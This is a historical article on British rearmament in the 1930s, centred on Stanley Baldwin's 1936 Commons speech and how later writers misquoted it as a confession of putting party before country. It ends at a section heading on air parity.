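# British rearmament in the 1930s and the fear of alarming voters

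## Britain's defences and politics before 1935

British rearmament was the expansion and re-equipment of the Royal Navy, the army and the Royal Air Force (RAF) between 1934 and the outbreak of war with Germany in September 1939. Politicians and historians have argued ever since about whether the government began too late and whether ministers held back because they feared the voters. Much of the argument concerns a speech in November 1936, in which the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told the House of Commons how he had judged public feeling three years earlier. Britain's forces in those years were small and largely out of date, for reasons that go back to the end of the First World War.

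### The legacy of 1914–18

The First World War killed about three-quarters of a million men from the British Isles. Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of British defence policy between the wars, argues that people in Britain could justify such losses only if this had been a war to end war. He says they also concluded that Britain's commitment to the Continent had been wrong, because it had drawn the country into a horrible war. Hostility to Germany faded fast. Every British government of the 1920s wanted to bring Germany back among the European powers on equal terms, and was willing to revise the Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace settlement that had capped the German army at 100,000 men and forbidden Germany an air force. Gibbs thinks that most British people in the early 1930s still saw war roughly as they had in the mid-1920s, and that Hitler's coming to power did not change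 their minds at once.

*Arms Races and the Coming of the Second World War* (2021), by a professor of war studies at King's College London, describes the belief, widespread in the 1920s, that an uncontrolled cycle of arming and counter-arming had caused the First World War. People who believed this had reason to oppose new weapons even if they were willing to fight, because they expected that a country that armed for safety would drive its neighbours to arm as well, putting all of them in more danger.

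The victors founded the League of Nations in 1920 partly to break that cycle. Its members promised to reduce their armaments and to act together against any state that went to war in breach of the League's rules. The second promise became known as collective security. The League had no forces of its own, so joint action depended on what its members were able and willing to send, and the United States never joined.

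Talks on a general reduction of arms took more than ten years to arrange. The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, during the Great Depression and while Japan was conquering Manchuria, in northern China. Germany demanded the same rights as its neighbours, while France wanted security guarantees before it gave up any weapons. Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933, and in October he took Germany out of both the conference and the League of Nations. The conference continued without result into 1934. Throughout those two years, British delegates argued for disarmament in Geneva, which made it awkward for ministers to ask Parliament for more weapons.

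### The Ten Year Rule

For thirteen years British governments told the armed forces to plan as if no great war was coming. In August 1919 the prime minister, David Lloyd George, told the Commons that the government had to pay pensions and the interest on its war debt and could not easily cut education. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* recounts that he named armaments as the only place where ministers could make "considerable reductions". That month the government instructed the services to base their estimates, the annual budget requests to Parliament, on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. Winston Churchill, the minister for both the army and the air force, supported the instruction. Defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £189 million in 1921–22, mostly because the government sent the wartime army home.

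In this first form the assumption had an end date, so an admiral could argue in 1925 that the ten years would be up in 1929 and that he should start building. In 1928 Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer in Baldwin's Conservative government, persuaded his colleagues to let the period roll forward. Ministers were now to assume that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years", according to M. M. Postan's *Introductory*, the opening chapter of his official history of war production (1952). The Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers and service chiefs discussed strategy, reviewed the assumption every year, and any department could challenge it. Until a challenge succeeded, however, the date by which the forces had to be ready stayed ten years away. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that nobody could rule out war for ten years from any given moment.

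Answering Churchill in November 1936, Baldwin gave three reasons for the economies of 1924–29. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that the government had still hoped for disarmament, had believed there was no danger of a major war within a decade, and had been very anxious to save money. He added that they had "all" done it, including the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the post Churchill held in those years. Baldwin had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but his list agrees with that of Gibbs, who attributes the gaps in the forces to the Ten Year Rule, the foreign-policy assumptions that had made it acceptable, and shortage of money.

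The effect of the rule itself is less certain. Postan holds that governments acting on it let the forces run down. Christopher Bell disagreed in a 2010 article on Churchill and the rule, and the bibliography of the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies sums up his claim as "impact minimal". Postan's own figures for spending on weapons and warlike stores, in millions of pounds, partly support Bell's claim.

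| Year to 31 March | Navy | RAF | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 1928 | 16.3 | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| 1930 | 14.4 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| 1931 | 10.7 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| 1932 | 10.3 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| 1933 | 10.7 | 7.8 | 1.6 |

Spending on weapons rose from a very low base for most of the 1920s. It fell sharply in 1930–31, after Churchill had left the Treasury, and nearly all of the fall was in naval spending. The slump had begun by then, and in 1930 Britain signed a treaty in London that limited its fleet. The Ten Year Rule probably did more to prevent increases than to cause cuts. It gave the Treasury a standing reason to refuse requests for more money, and it left programmes that ministers had already approved without the money to carry them out.

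After Japan attacked Manchuria and Shanghai, the Chiefs of Staff, the professional heads of the three services, protested that they could not defend British interests in Asia. The Cabinet abandoned the rule in March 1932, but warned the services not to take this as a licence to spend without regard to the country's "very serious financial and economic situation". Spending on weapons fell slightly the following year, and the RAF's share fell by about a tenth. The Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, puts total defence spending at £108 million in 1933 and £137 million in 1935.

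### The forces in the early 1930s

The navy had suffered least. Its target was the "one-power standard", a fleet equal to that of any other single country, which in practice meant Japan. According to Postan's *Introductory* chapter, the navy met this standard on paper. But many of its ships were old, and modernising the fleet at the replacement rate allowed by the 1930 treaty would have taken about fifteen years.

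In 1923 the government decided that the RAF should have 52 squadrons for home defence. The RAF received no aircraft for new squadrons in 1932 or 1933, and at the beginning of 1934 it had 42 squadrons. The army fared worst of the three services. It had about £2 million a year for weapons, less than nine per cent of what the country spent on armaments, and its standard field gun in 1935 was still the 18-pounder of the First World War.

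Britain's arms industry had also shrunk. The Royal Arsenal at Woolwich employed 65,000 people in 1918 and fewer than 7,000 by 1933. There were at least four large private armament firms in 1913, but only one survived in 1934. The Westland aircraft company tried for a time to stay in business by making stainless steel beer barrels. A government that decided to rearm in 1934 would therefore have to wait for machine tools and skilled workers before it got many weapons, however much money it allocated.

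The service chiefs knew most of this and reported "serious deficiencies" in every branch of the forces, according to an official review of 1935 (The National Archives, *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935*). In November 1933 the government set up the Defence Requirements Committee, a group of officials and service chiefs, to work out how to correct the worst deficiencies.

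### The crisis of 1931 and the National Government

Ramsay MacDonald had led a minority Labour government since 1929. By the summer of 1931 more than two and a half million people were out of work, the budget was in deficit, and foreign holders of sterling were selling it. Bankers and the opposition parties demanded cuts in spending. MacDonald's Cabinet split over whether to reduce unemployment benefit and resigned in August. A coalition, the National Government, replaced it.

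MacDonald stayed on as prime minister. At the king's request he formed a coalition with the Conservatives and the Liberals, supposedly for the length of the emergency, and the Labour Party expelled him. In September the new government took the pound off the gold standard. In October it won more than 550 of the 615 seats in a general election, about 470 of them Conservative. Labour was left with around fifty. In *The Conservative Party 1900-1939*, the historian Philip Williamson describes the government that followed as a coalition of Conservatives with "Liberal and Labour splinter groups". It called itself the National Government and lasted until 1940.

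Baldwin had been prime minister twice in the 1920s but did not return to the post until June 1935, though later accounts often treat him as in charge from the start. From 1931 he led by far the largest party in the coalition but served under MacDonald as Lord President of the Council, a senior post without a department. The offices that matter most for rearmament changed hands as follows.

| Office | November 1931 to June 1935 | June 1935 to May 1937 | From May 1937 |
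|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Ramsay MacDonald | Stanley Baldwin | Neville Chamberlain |
| Chancellor of the Exchequer | Neville Chamberlain | Neville Chamberlain | Sir John Simon |
| Foreign Secretary | Sir John Simon | Sir Samuel Hoare; Anthony Eden from December 1935 | Anthony Eden; Lord Halifax from February 1938 |
| Secretary of State for Air | Lord Londonderry | Lord Swinton | Lord Swinton; Sir Kingsley Wood from May 1938 |

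Baldwin became associated with defence partly because he spoke about it so often. Williamson (2004), in *Baldwin's Reputation*, notes that from late 1933 he spoke repeatedly on behalf of MacDonald's Cabinet about the danger from dictatorships, and that in 1934 he announced the government's plans for the air force. Chamberlain, as Chancellor, set the limits on arms spending in 1934 and 1935. Drawing on the official records, Gibbs similarly describes Baldwin as having less influence on defence than his biographers had supposed, and Chamberlain as imposing his own views early. Churchill held no office between 1929 and September 1939, and attacked the government's defence policy as a Conservative backbencher.

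### How the Treasury controlled spending

A Chancellor could shape defence policy because every department needed the Treasury's agreement before it spent money. Each winter the Admiralty, the War Office and the Air Ministry drew up estimates for the financial year that began in April, and Treasury officials questioned individual items. If the minister and the Chancellor could not agree, the dispute went to the Cabinet before the House of Commons voted the money. The International Churchill Society (2012) describes how Churchill, as Chancellor in the late 1920s, reviewed requests, ranked them and looked for the revenue to pay for them. Gibbs cautions against assuming that, once the Cabinet had approved an allocation, a department could spend it without further Treasury interference.

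The events of 1931 strengthened the Treasury's position. Postan explains in *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, the second chapter of his history, that official opinion blamed government extravagance for worsening the slump, if not causing it, and saw drastic cuts in spending and taxation as the only cure. The National Government had taken office on that programme, so ministers who asked for a large arms budget in 1933 were asking their colleagues to abandon the coalition's original purpose.

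### Where the parties stood

Labour began the 1930s committed to disarmament and the League. Arthur Henderson, its former Foreign Secretary, presided over the Geneva conference, and George Lansbury, who led the party from 1932 to 1935, was a Christian pacifist. Unlike Lansbury, most Labour politicians would support force on behalf of the League, but they did not trust the National Government with more weapons. Labour moved a vote of censure against the expansion of the RAF in July 1934 and kept voting against the annual service estimates until 1937.

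The Liberals had split in 1931. One group, under Sir John Simon, stayed in the government. The other, under Sir Herbert Samuel, resigned its ministerial posts in 1932 over tariffs, moved to the opposition benches in November 1933, and supported Labour's censure motion the following summer. Samuel's group believed in collective security and strongly disliked the private arms trade. Their views softened only slowly. As late as November 1936, Hansard records, the Liberal member Graham White called it "repugnant to all decent-feeling people" that arms makers should grow rich from war, and described collective security as the only policy on which the country could reach any unity.

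Both opposition parties were pressing the government to arm less, while Conservatives such as Churchill were pressing it to arm more. The government's majority was large enough that it could ignore either side in the Commons and pass any defence budget it liked, but it still had to face the voters at a general election due by the autumn of 1936.

### Dates for reference

- **February–March 1932:** The Disarmament Conference opens in Geneva; the Cabinet gives up the Ten Year Rule.
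- **January 1933:** Hitler becomes chancellor of Germany.
- **October 1933:** Germany leaves the conference and the League; the government loses a by-election at East Fulham, in London.
- **November 1933:** The government sets up the Defence Requirements Committee.
- **July 1934:** Baldwin, who has promised air parity with Germany that spring, announces an expansion of the RAF.
- **March 1935:** The government publishes its first Defence White Paper; Germany repudiates the arms limits of the Versailles treaty.
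- **June 1935:** Baldwin succeeds MacDonald as prime minister.
- **November 1935:** The National Government wins a general election.
- **February–March 1936:** The Cabinet adopts a full rearmament programme; German troops enter the demilitarised Rhineland.
- **November 1936:** Baldwin answers Churchill in the Commons.
- **May 1937:** Chamberlain succeeds Baldwin.
- **March–September 1938:** Germany annexes Austria; at Munich, Britain and France agree to let it take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia.
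- **September 1939:** Germany invades Poland, and Britain declares war.

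## What Baldwin said in 1936 and how it was retold

Baldwin made his famous remark on 12 November 1936, on the second day of a Commons debate on defence. The formal subject was a Liberal complaint that the government had not acted on a Royal Commission's report on the arms trade, but most speakers wanted to discuss how well Britain was rearming. Churchill attacked the government that afternoon, and Baldwin began his reply at a quarter to seven. The disputed passage takes up about two of the speech's sixteen columns in Hansard (columns 1143 to 1145), between a long account of aircraft production and his reasons for refusing to create a Ministry of Supply.

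### Churchill's attack

Churchill had put down an amendment in the same words as one he had moved in November 1934. He reminded the House that leading Conservative newspapers had called him alarmist then, and that Lloyd George had congratulated Baldwin on demolishing Churchill's "extravagant fears". In the two years since, Germany had introduced conscription, built a large air force in breach of its treaties and occupied the Rhineland. Churchill said nobody would have believed him if he had forecast all that in 1934.

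Churchill then turned a minister's words against the government. Two days earlier Sir Thomas Inskip, whom Baldwin had appointed Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence in March, had regretted "the years that the locust hath eaten", a phrase from the Old Testament. Williamson notes that ministers had applied it to a period that included Churchill's own defence cuts as Chancellor. Churchill applied it to the years after Hitler came to power. He recalled that the Conservative conference of 1933 had voted unanimously to express its "grave anxiety" about imperial defence and had told the Chancellor of the day that the party would cheerfully bear the necessary taxes.

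Churchill's remarks about the 1935 election matter most for how the story was later retold. He said that Baldwin, soon after becoming prime minister, had made serious statements about the need to rearm, and that "he fought, and largely won, the General Election upon that issue". But Baldwin had also given voters his word that there would be "no great armaments", and Churchill could not see how that fitted with a promise to match the German air force. He therefore accused Baldwin of asking for rearmament in contradictory terms and then being slow to carry it out, not of hiding it from the voters.

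Churchill took his evidence of slowness from 1935 and 1936. In July 1935 nearly 200 Conservative MPs had told Baldwin that they wanted one minister to co-ordinate the three services, but Baldwin had waited until the following March to appoint him. Churchill argued that the government would have saved much more than those nine months if it had ordered machine tools before the election. He said the preliminary work would have cost "a couple of millions" and caused no serious political trouble at home or abroad. He had heard people say that the government had no mandate for rearmament until the election, and he called this "wholly inadmissible". He argued that ministers had an absolute duty to protect the public, that they had enormous majorities in both Houses, and that the country had always done its duty once it knew the facts.

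Churchill also listed what the army lacked, including anti-tank guns and short-range wireless sets, and described a company of London Territorials, part-time soldiers, practising searchlight drill without searchlights. He estimated that the home air force had about two-thirds of the strength of Germany's. He said the government was "decided only to be undecided, resolved to be irresolute, adamant for drift". He asked for a small committee of independent MPs to question ministers and report to the House.

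### Baldwin's argument

Baldwin conceded that "we started late". He blamed the whole Cabinet, including Churchill, for the spending cuts of the 1920s, and cited the financial crisis to excuse the delay in 1931–32. He said his real disagreement with Churchill was over the years from 1933 onwards.

Baldwin began by repeating a claim he had often made, that "a democracy is always two years behind the dictator", and said he believed this had been true of rearmament. He then told the House that he would give his own views "with an appalling frankness".

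Baldwin said that he and his friends had all been very worried about Europe from 1933. But the Disarmament Conference was still sitting in Geneva, and he thought "pacifist feeling" in Britain was probably at its strongest since the war. "I am speaking of 1933 and 1934," he added. He used "pacifist" to cover the widespread wish for disarmament and for action through the League, as well as the refusal of all war. As evidence he cited the East Fulham by-election of autumn 1933. He said the government had lost the seat "on no issue but the pacifist", and that people had mobbed its candidate for a guarded reference to defence.

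Baldwin said that, as "the leader of a great party", he had then asked himself what chance there was of that feeling changing enough "within the next year or two" for the country to give a mandate for rearmament. He asked whether anybody thought "this pacific democracy" would have rallied to the cry "at that moment" if he had "gone to the country" (fought a general election) and said that Germany was rearming and Britain must do the same. He said he knew of no surer way to bring about "the loss of the election from my point of view".

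Baldwin went on to say that the country had learned of its danger from "certain events" in the winter of 1934–35, which he did not name. He had only chosen a moment for the election "perhaps less unfortunate than another might have been", and the government had won a large majority. But he could imagine that it might "at that time, by advocating certain courses, have been a great deal less successful". The voters, he said, had given the government a mandate for something that nobody would have believed possible a year earlier.

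Churchill had also argued that the government's 1931 majority would have let it rearm in 1933 or 1934 without consulting anyone. Baldwin replied that "arming without a mandate" would have "defeated entirely the end I had in view", and he claimed that the government had not done so, apart from a "slightly increased air programme". He conceded that he might be wrong, and offered all this as an explanation of his actions.

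Churchill had just asked why ministers wasted nine months in 1935 and 1936, and why they had not spent two million pounds that nobody would have grudged them. Baldwin remarked that Churchill's demand was "more modest" than usual and then, oddly, explained why he had not fought an election on rearmament in 1933 or 1934. A listener still thinking about Churchill's complaints about 1935 could easily have thought Baldwin was talking about that year too.

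The two men disagreed about how voters change their minds. Churchill thought that ministers could persuade the country by telling it the facts. Baldwin thought that it had to be persuaded mostly by events, and that a leader who moved too far ahead of voters would lose both their votes and the policy. The people "may come a little late", he said, but once they came nothing would break their unity. Neither man offered much evidence beyond one by-election in Baldwin's case and a vote at a Conservative party conference in Churchill's.

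### What the passage can bear

The text of Baldwin's 1936 speech rules out the best-known version of the story, in which he admitted that he had put off or hidden rearmament because it would have lost him the 1935 election. He spoke of losing an election at "that moment", which refers to the years he had just named. Three sentences later he describes the 1935 election as the one that gave him his mandate, so it cannot be the one that rearmament would have lost.

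Baldwin had also made the same claim about 1935 before Churchill attacked him. Papers Past's *Arms Increase*, a cable printed in New Zealand, reports him telling an audience at Bewdley in April 1936 that the government had received a mandate at the last election to proceed with rearmament. That July a deputation of Conservative critics, including Churchill, Leo Amery, Austen Chamberlain, Lord Winterton and Lord Lloyd, came to see him privately about defence. According to Williamson, Baldwin gave them much the same argument he later gave the Commons, and put it better. He spoke of having won the election with a "perfectly free hand on arms". He is unlikely to have told some of the same men in November that he had not dared to ask for a free hand.

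The passage does support a narrower criticism, based on the sentence about "certain courses". "At that time" most naturally means November 1935, so Baldwin was saying that he could have advocated things in the campaign that would have cost him seats, and implying that he had left them out. He did not say what they were, but a much larger programme, conscription, or a Ministry of Supply with compulsory powers over industry would fit. Next to the promise of "no great armaments", the sentence is good evidence that he trimmed the case for rearmament to suit the voters. It does not show that he concealed the policy itself, and "less successful" suggests a smaller majority more than defeat.

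Critics can also point to the words "within the next year or two". Two years from the autumn of 1933 extends to the actual election, as well as covering any hypothetical one. By his own account, Baldwin was thinking about how voters would react to rearmament throughout that period.

It is harder to tell from his words whether he put party before country. He spoke as a party leader, and of losing "from my point of view", which sounds like a party calculation. Yet he also said that arming without a mandate would have defeated his purpose, which was rearmament. He did not explain in November 1936 that defeat would have handed power to parties that opposed rearmament, and many of his listeners did not work this out for themselves. Williamson records that he did make the point privately during the war, saying that a rush to arms would have endangered the re-election of the only grouping committed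 to national defence. By then he had four years of criticism to answer.

The passage also does not prove its claim about 1933–34. Baldwin was under attack and describing his motives three years after the event. His account shows how he wanted MPs to understand the delay, but establishing whether public feeling caused it requires evidence from 1933 and 1934. He undersold himself on one point. In a letter to *The Times*, *The truth about Stanley Baldwin and appeasement*, Lexden (2019) counts 41 new RAF squadrons commissioned in 1934 and another 39 the next year, much more than a slight increase. But Lexden is a Conservative Party historian and was defending Baldwin. Squadrons also took a long time to form, and Inskip could count only 80 at home in November 1936.

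### The first reactions

Baldwin's ministers, whom Williamson describes as bewildered, thought he had made their record look weaker than it was. A week later Lord Halifax, one of his closest colleagues, tried to repair the damage in the House of Lords. Halifax denied that the government had lost time in its defence preparations or that ministers had failed to make the case for further rearmament before the election. His defence is hard to reconcile with Baldwin's, which tried to explain why there had been a delay.

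Conservative critics took the speech as a confession that the government had never faced up to rearmament before 1935, for electoral reasons. The next day Churchill wrote in a private letter, quoted in Langworth's *Churchill's Consistency*, that he had never heard "such a squalid confession" from a public man. The hostile reading therefore dates from the time of the speech. At first, critics charged the government with delay before 1935, and Baldwin's words lend that charge some support. The Spectator (1936) took up a different part of the speech in its leading article of 20 November, "Can Democracy Be Trusted?", which began by calling Baldwin's thinking aloud "always interesting and sometimes disconcerting".

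Speaking at Glasgow about a week after the debate, Baldwin said that he had "nothing to withdraw and nothing to retract", according to the *New Zealand Herald*'s London correspondent in *Mr. Baldwin's Speech* (Papers Past). He repeated that no one could suppose the government would have got "a verdict on rearmament" in 1934, and said that 1935 was the earliest that voters might have given one. He explained that a dictator could reverse a policy in a night and find the people still following him in the morning, but no democratic statesman could.

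This time he named two events that had changed people's minds, Germany's repudiation of the military clauses of the Versailles treaty and Italy's war on Abyssinia. The war began in October 1935, about six weeks before the election and long after the winter he had mentioned in the Commons. He also gave some credit to "a certain amount of campaigning", a concession to Churchill's view that ministers could lead opinion.

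The same newspaper report contains an early example of the error. The correspondent, writing on 21 November, nine days after the debate, began by saying that Baldwin had said the government would have lost "the last election" if it had declared two years earlier that Britain must rearm. This moved the defeat from a hypothetical election to the real one. The report went on to describe a speech in which Baldwin said he had fought the last election on rearmament and won.

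The far left made the opposite accusation. Rust (1937), in *Labour and Armaments*, a pamphlet for the Communist Party, claimed that Baldwin had concealed his rearmament policy to win the 1935 election, by posing as a loyal friend of the League of Nations. Rust called this the "Great Deception". He quoted the key sentences inaccurately and without Baldwin's dates, and he wanted Labour to keep voting against the government's arms estimates. By 1937, critics were using the same passage to accuse Baldwin both of rearming too late and of hiding rearmament from voters. Rust's claim is hard to believe, because Labour's own 1935 manifesto, which Williamson quotes, warned that Baldwin wanted a "vast and expensive rearmament".

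### The cut extract of 1938

After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, Churchill published *Arms and the Covenant*, a volume of his speeches on defence and foreign policy that his son Randolph edited. It includes an extract from Baldwin's reply. Williamson compared the book with Hansard and found that the extract leaves out Baldwin's reference to Churchill's share in the cuts of the 1920s. The extract has four other omissions that affect the meaning, three of them unmarked, and it ends before Baldwin says that the government sought and won a mandate for rearmament in 1935.

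The book also left about 230 words out of Churchill's own speech without marking the omission, including his statement that Baldwin had "fought, and largely won" the election on rearmament. It nevertheless stated that it had omitted nothing for reasons of "political inconvenience". Anyone who relied on it would have read Baldwin saying that rearmament meant losing an election, but would not have learned that he then won one on the issue, or that Churchill had said so the same afternoon.

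This comparison is the strongest part of Williamson's case, because anyone with the two texts can repeat it. He thinks the shortened version was almost certainly the source of later misquotations, and he found Churchill's official biographer, Martin Gilbert, still using it in 1976.

By the end of 1938 several groups were using the story. After Munich, Lord Lloyd, who had sat in the July deputation, accused Baldwin in the Lords of "responsibility for failure to rearm". Supporters of Chamberlain said that Baldwin's refusal to rearm had made appeasement inevitable, although Chamberlain had set the spending limits himself. Harold Laski, a Labour intellectual, included the supposed confession in a book on parliamentary government. On the day war began, Peter Howard wrote in the *Sunday Express* that in 1935 Baldwin had not told voters the truth about rearmament.

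### *Guilty Men* and *The Gathering Storm*

Howard, Michael Foot and Frank Owen, three journalists on Lord Beaverbrook's newspapers, wrote *Guilty Men* in the summer of 1940, after the evacuation from Dunkirk, and signed it "Cato". They wanted to drive Chamberlain and his allies out of Churchill's new coalition, and they blamed the army's lack of equipment on the ministers of the 1930s. They presented Baldwin's remarks of November 1936 as a statement about the 1935 election. Early printings made this reading seem more plausible by dating the East Fulham by-election to 1935 instead of 1933. The publisher corrected the date in later printings that year, but Williamson found the mistake repeated without comment in a 1998 reprint.

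Foot had particular reason to know better, because as a Labour candidate in 1935 he had attacked Baldwin for seeking "a mandate for rearmament". He later attributed the book's notoriety largely to the "reckless and wanton" nature of its charges.

For most of the war the coalition parties agreed to share the blame for the 1930s. Ernest Bevin, the Labour minister of labour, told Baldwin that he was angry to see one man blamed for a national failure. But in April 1945, with an election coming, Bevin said that the Conservatives had won in 1935 "on a lie – a self-confessed lie". The Conservative politician Quintin Hogg replied in *The Left Was Never Right* that the polemicists had made a travesty of the speech and, correctly, that Baldwin had fought the election on a demand to rearm. Hogg's party made little use of the argument because defending the old government meant criticising Churchill,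 its greatest electoral asset.

Churchill's own account in *The Gathering Storm* (1948), the first volume of his war memoirs, reached a much larger public. He used the shortened extract again and wrote that Baldwin had avowed he had "not done his duty in regard to national safety" for fear of losing the election. He mentioned neither the government's defence white papers of 1935 to 1937 nor what Baldwin had told him in July 1936 about a free hand on arms. An index entry for Baldwin reads "confesses putting party before country". Later writers have often quoted it as Churchill's verdict, but Williamson reports that the publishers prepared the index and that Churchill did not approve it. The entry is still a fair summary of the page it refers to.

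Langworth cites the letter of 1936 and the memoir of 1948 to show that Churchill was consistent, and on Baldwin's motives he was, at least on those two dates. But by 1948 he had stopped saying that Baldwin fought the 1935 election on rearmament, and without that fact "losing the election" seems to refer to that election. In the weeks before it, he had also praised Baldwin warmly, saying that he had won more confidence and goodwill than any other statesman he could remember. Williamson explains the harsher tone of 1948 partly by Churchill's new campaign to warn the West about the Soviet Union, since his new warnings would carry more weight the more completely his warnings about Germany had been ignored.

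### Bassett's rebuttal and Williamson's correction

Reginald Bassett, who taught politics at the London School of Economics, answered both books in the *Cambridge Journal* in November 1948. He analysed the whole passage in Hansard, from which others had quoted a few lines. He showed that Baldwin had been talking about 1933 and 1934 when he spoke of losing an election, and that Baldwin had said he sought and won a mandate in 1935. Bassett considered the "confession" a legend with "immense political influence".

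A columnist in The Spectator defended Baldwin that December against the objection that he could not have called an election in 1933 or 1934 because he was not prime minister then. The columnist replied that Baldwin, as head of the Conservative majority, could have forced one whenever he liked. This is plausible, since the coalition could not have governed without his party. But the columnist also claimed that nobody had misunderstood the speech at the time, which Churchill's letter and Rust's pamphlet both disprove. Like some of Baldwin's critics, the columnist was careless with the record. He put the 1935 election in the wrong month and quoted Churchill as saying that Baldwin "fought, and won" it, leaving out the word "largely".

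Bassett's article changed few minds at first. Samuel Hoare, Baldwin's foreign secretary in 1935, read it and hired Bassett to help with his memoirs. The official history of *The Times* accepted in its bibliography that Bassett had refuted a popular myth, but its text, according to Williamson, supported the hostile account of the 1930s. G. M. Young, whom Baldwin had chosen as his biographer, dismissed the article as "of no importance". Young was the first person other than ministers and officials to read the Cabinet records of the period, yet his 1952 book reproduced the usual shortened passage and printed the index entry from *The Gathering Storm* near the front.

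People were still arguing about the speech in October 1955. In a letter to *The Spectator*, *Baldwin and Rearmament*, Maxwell (1955) wrote that the Labour politician Hugh Gaitskell had got it wrong, and so had the magazine's columnist in correcting him. The columnist thought Baldwin meant the Fulham by-election. Maxwell pointed out that Baldwin had used Fulham only as evidence of the public mood, and that the election he expected to lose was a hypothetical general election in 1933 or 1934.

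Williamson agrees with Bassett about 1935 but thinks Bassett misread the rest. Bassett supposed that ministers had decided in 1933–34 to postpone both rearmament and a general election. Williamson thinks Baldwin was describing what would have happened if he had done as Churchill wished, not reporting such a decision. Baldwin's son Windham had made a similar argument in a 1955 book. He held that ministers in 1933–34 had not thought anything larger than the successive increases in the RAF necessary or desirable, so they were not holding back a big programme until voters would accept it.

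The speech is less clear on this point than on the question about 1935. Baldwin never says in it that the Cabinet had considered an election or shelved a programme, which favours Williamson. But he also says "I asked myself" and calls the passage an explanation of his action, so he is claiming to describe what he thought at the time and not only a hypothetical case. The Cabinet's papers are better evidence than the speech of whether he held back because of the voters, but if he did, it makes little difference whether one calls that postponing rearmament or declining to propose it.

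Williamson also passes over the sentence about "certain courses", which best supports the critics. He accepts that the speed and scale of the government's programmes can legitimately be criticised, but objects that "failed to rearm quickly enough" became, in common use, "failed to rearm".

### Why the story survived

Williamson argues that the story was accepted mainly because blaming a few men was convenient for everyone else. Labour and the Liberals had opposed rearmament in 1935, Beaverbrook's newspapers had supported appeasement, and most Conservative MPs had voted loyally for Baldwin and then for Chamberlain. All of them could blame two discredited leaders and overlook their own records. After May 1940, the story also gave the wartime coalition a respectable origin by presenting it as a clean break with the government that had failed.

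Baldwin did nothing to stop the retelling. When he retired, he had promised to keep out of party politics. He also disliked politicians who justified themselves in memoirs, and he thought that a reply in wartime would only provoke more abuse. He admitted in private that the "appalling frankness" passage had been a mistake. He kept no diary and wrote few political letters, so even sympathetic historians had little in his own words to set against Churchill's memoirs. Those memoirs quoted documents and sold in huge numbers, and their author was famous.

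The story survived for another twenty years because the archives were closed. In 1957 Windham Baldwin and Sir Graham Vincent, a former Downing Street official, obtained special permission to use government papers for a book on rearmament. Vincent found the record of the July 1936 meeting, with Stanley Baldwin's words about a free hand on arms. Cabinet Office officials saw that it contradicted Churchill's accusation and worried whether it was "politically expedient to reveal it now". They eventually stopped the book, but on the ground that former civil servants could not publish from official documents.

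The government opened most records of the period from 1967, and specialist historians soon dropped the story, but the public did not. In the early 1980s, Conservative MPs proposed a statue of Baldwin for the House of Commons. Michael Foot, by then leader of the Labour Party, blocked it, still citing *Guilty Men*.

Williamson can prove the cuts in the printed text, but his account of why people kept repeating the story is an interpretation. Self-interest explains quite well why Foot and Bevin repeated it, but it explains less about the many readers and teachers who had seen only the short version and had no reason to doubt it.

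### Baldwin in recent arguments about defence

Lexden wrote his 2019 letter to correct an article by Max Hastings in *The Times* that mentioned people's contempt for Baldwin over his association with appeasement. Lexden quoted an earlier book in which Williamson doubts that Churchill would have acted very differently in Baldwin's place.

Baldwin's name came up again in the 2026 debate over British military spending. An article in The Spectator Australia accused the Labour government of two years of "Baldwinian equivocation" on defence and recommended Baldwin's premiership as a lesson for Andy Burnham, should he replace Sir Keir Starmer as prime minister. The phrase uses Baldwin's name to mean saying one thing about defence and doing another. That is closer to Churchill's complaint in November 1936 than to the later story of a confession, and the "certain courses" sentence gives it some basis.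 The journalist Stephen Pollard instead compared Starmer unfavourably with Chamberlain, because Chamberlain had at least seen the need to rearm by 1935 and found money for it.

Chatham House's *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (2026) describes a conflict between two fears. Chamberlain and those who agreed with him dreaded war, and wanted to rearm without inflation or heavy borrowing. Churchill and the service ministries dreaded defeat, and Churchill suggested in July 1936 that arms might take as much as 30 per cent of industrial capacity. This account fits the debate of 12 November better than the confession story does. Baldwin told the House that the practical difference between him and Churchill was how far to disrupt trade, industry and finance to rearm faster, and he spent more of his speech on that than on Fulham and the voters.

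## What ministers knew about German rearmament

The charge that Baldwin delayed rearmament for fear of the voters holds only if ministers had already seen the danger from Germany, as he later said they had. Officials identified Germany as the main threat early, but for several years everyone in Britain, including Churchill, was partly guessing at the size of the German air force.

### The official warning of 1933–34

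The Chiefs of Staff reported every year on the country's defences. Before they wrote the October 1933 report, the Foreign Office told them that the international situation had become markedly worse in the past twelve months. Baldwin described this to the Commons on 22 May 1935 (Hansard, *Defence Policy*, 1935). The chiefs were therefore preparing their warning in the same month as the East Fulham by-election. The Defence Requirements Committee followed in November, and the chiefs sat on it with officials from the Treasury and the Foreign Office.

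In January 1934 Sir Warren Fisher, the Treasury's member on the committee, wrote a sharply worded paper calling Germany the "ultimate potential enemy" against which Britain should direct its long-term defence policy. The committee took the same view in its report at the end of February. It thought Germany a greater danger than Japan, though a less immediate one. It did not expect war with Germany soon and allowed about five years, until about 1939, to get the forces ready.

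A committee of ministers then spent about three months on the report, under MacDonald and, for the last month, Baldwin. *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of the official history of the RAF reproduced on ibiblio, quotes their belief that "the mere announcement of a substantial increase would act as a deterrent". The air programme of July 1934 put nearly all its new aircraft into squadrons and provided very little for reserves. That made sense only if ministers hoped to impress Hitler and did not expect to fight him for some years.

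In a speech printed as International Churchill Society's *May 2, 1935* (1935), Churchill said he had begun warning about German rearmament in the autumn of 1932, before Hitler took office. By 1934 he and the government agreed that Germany was rearming and that this was dangerous, but they disagreed about how fast it was happening.

### The promise of air parity

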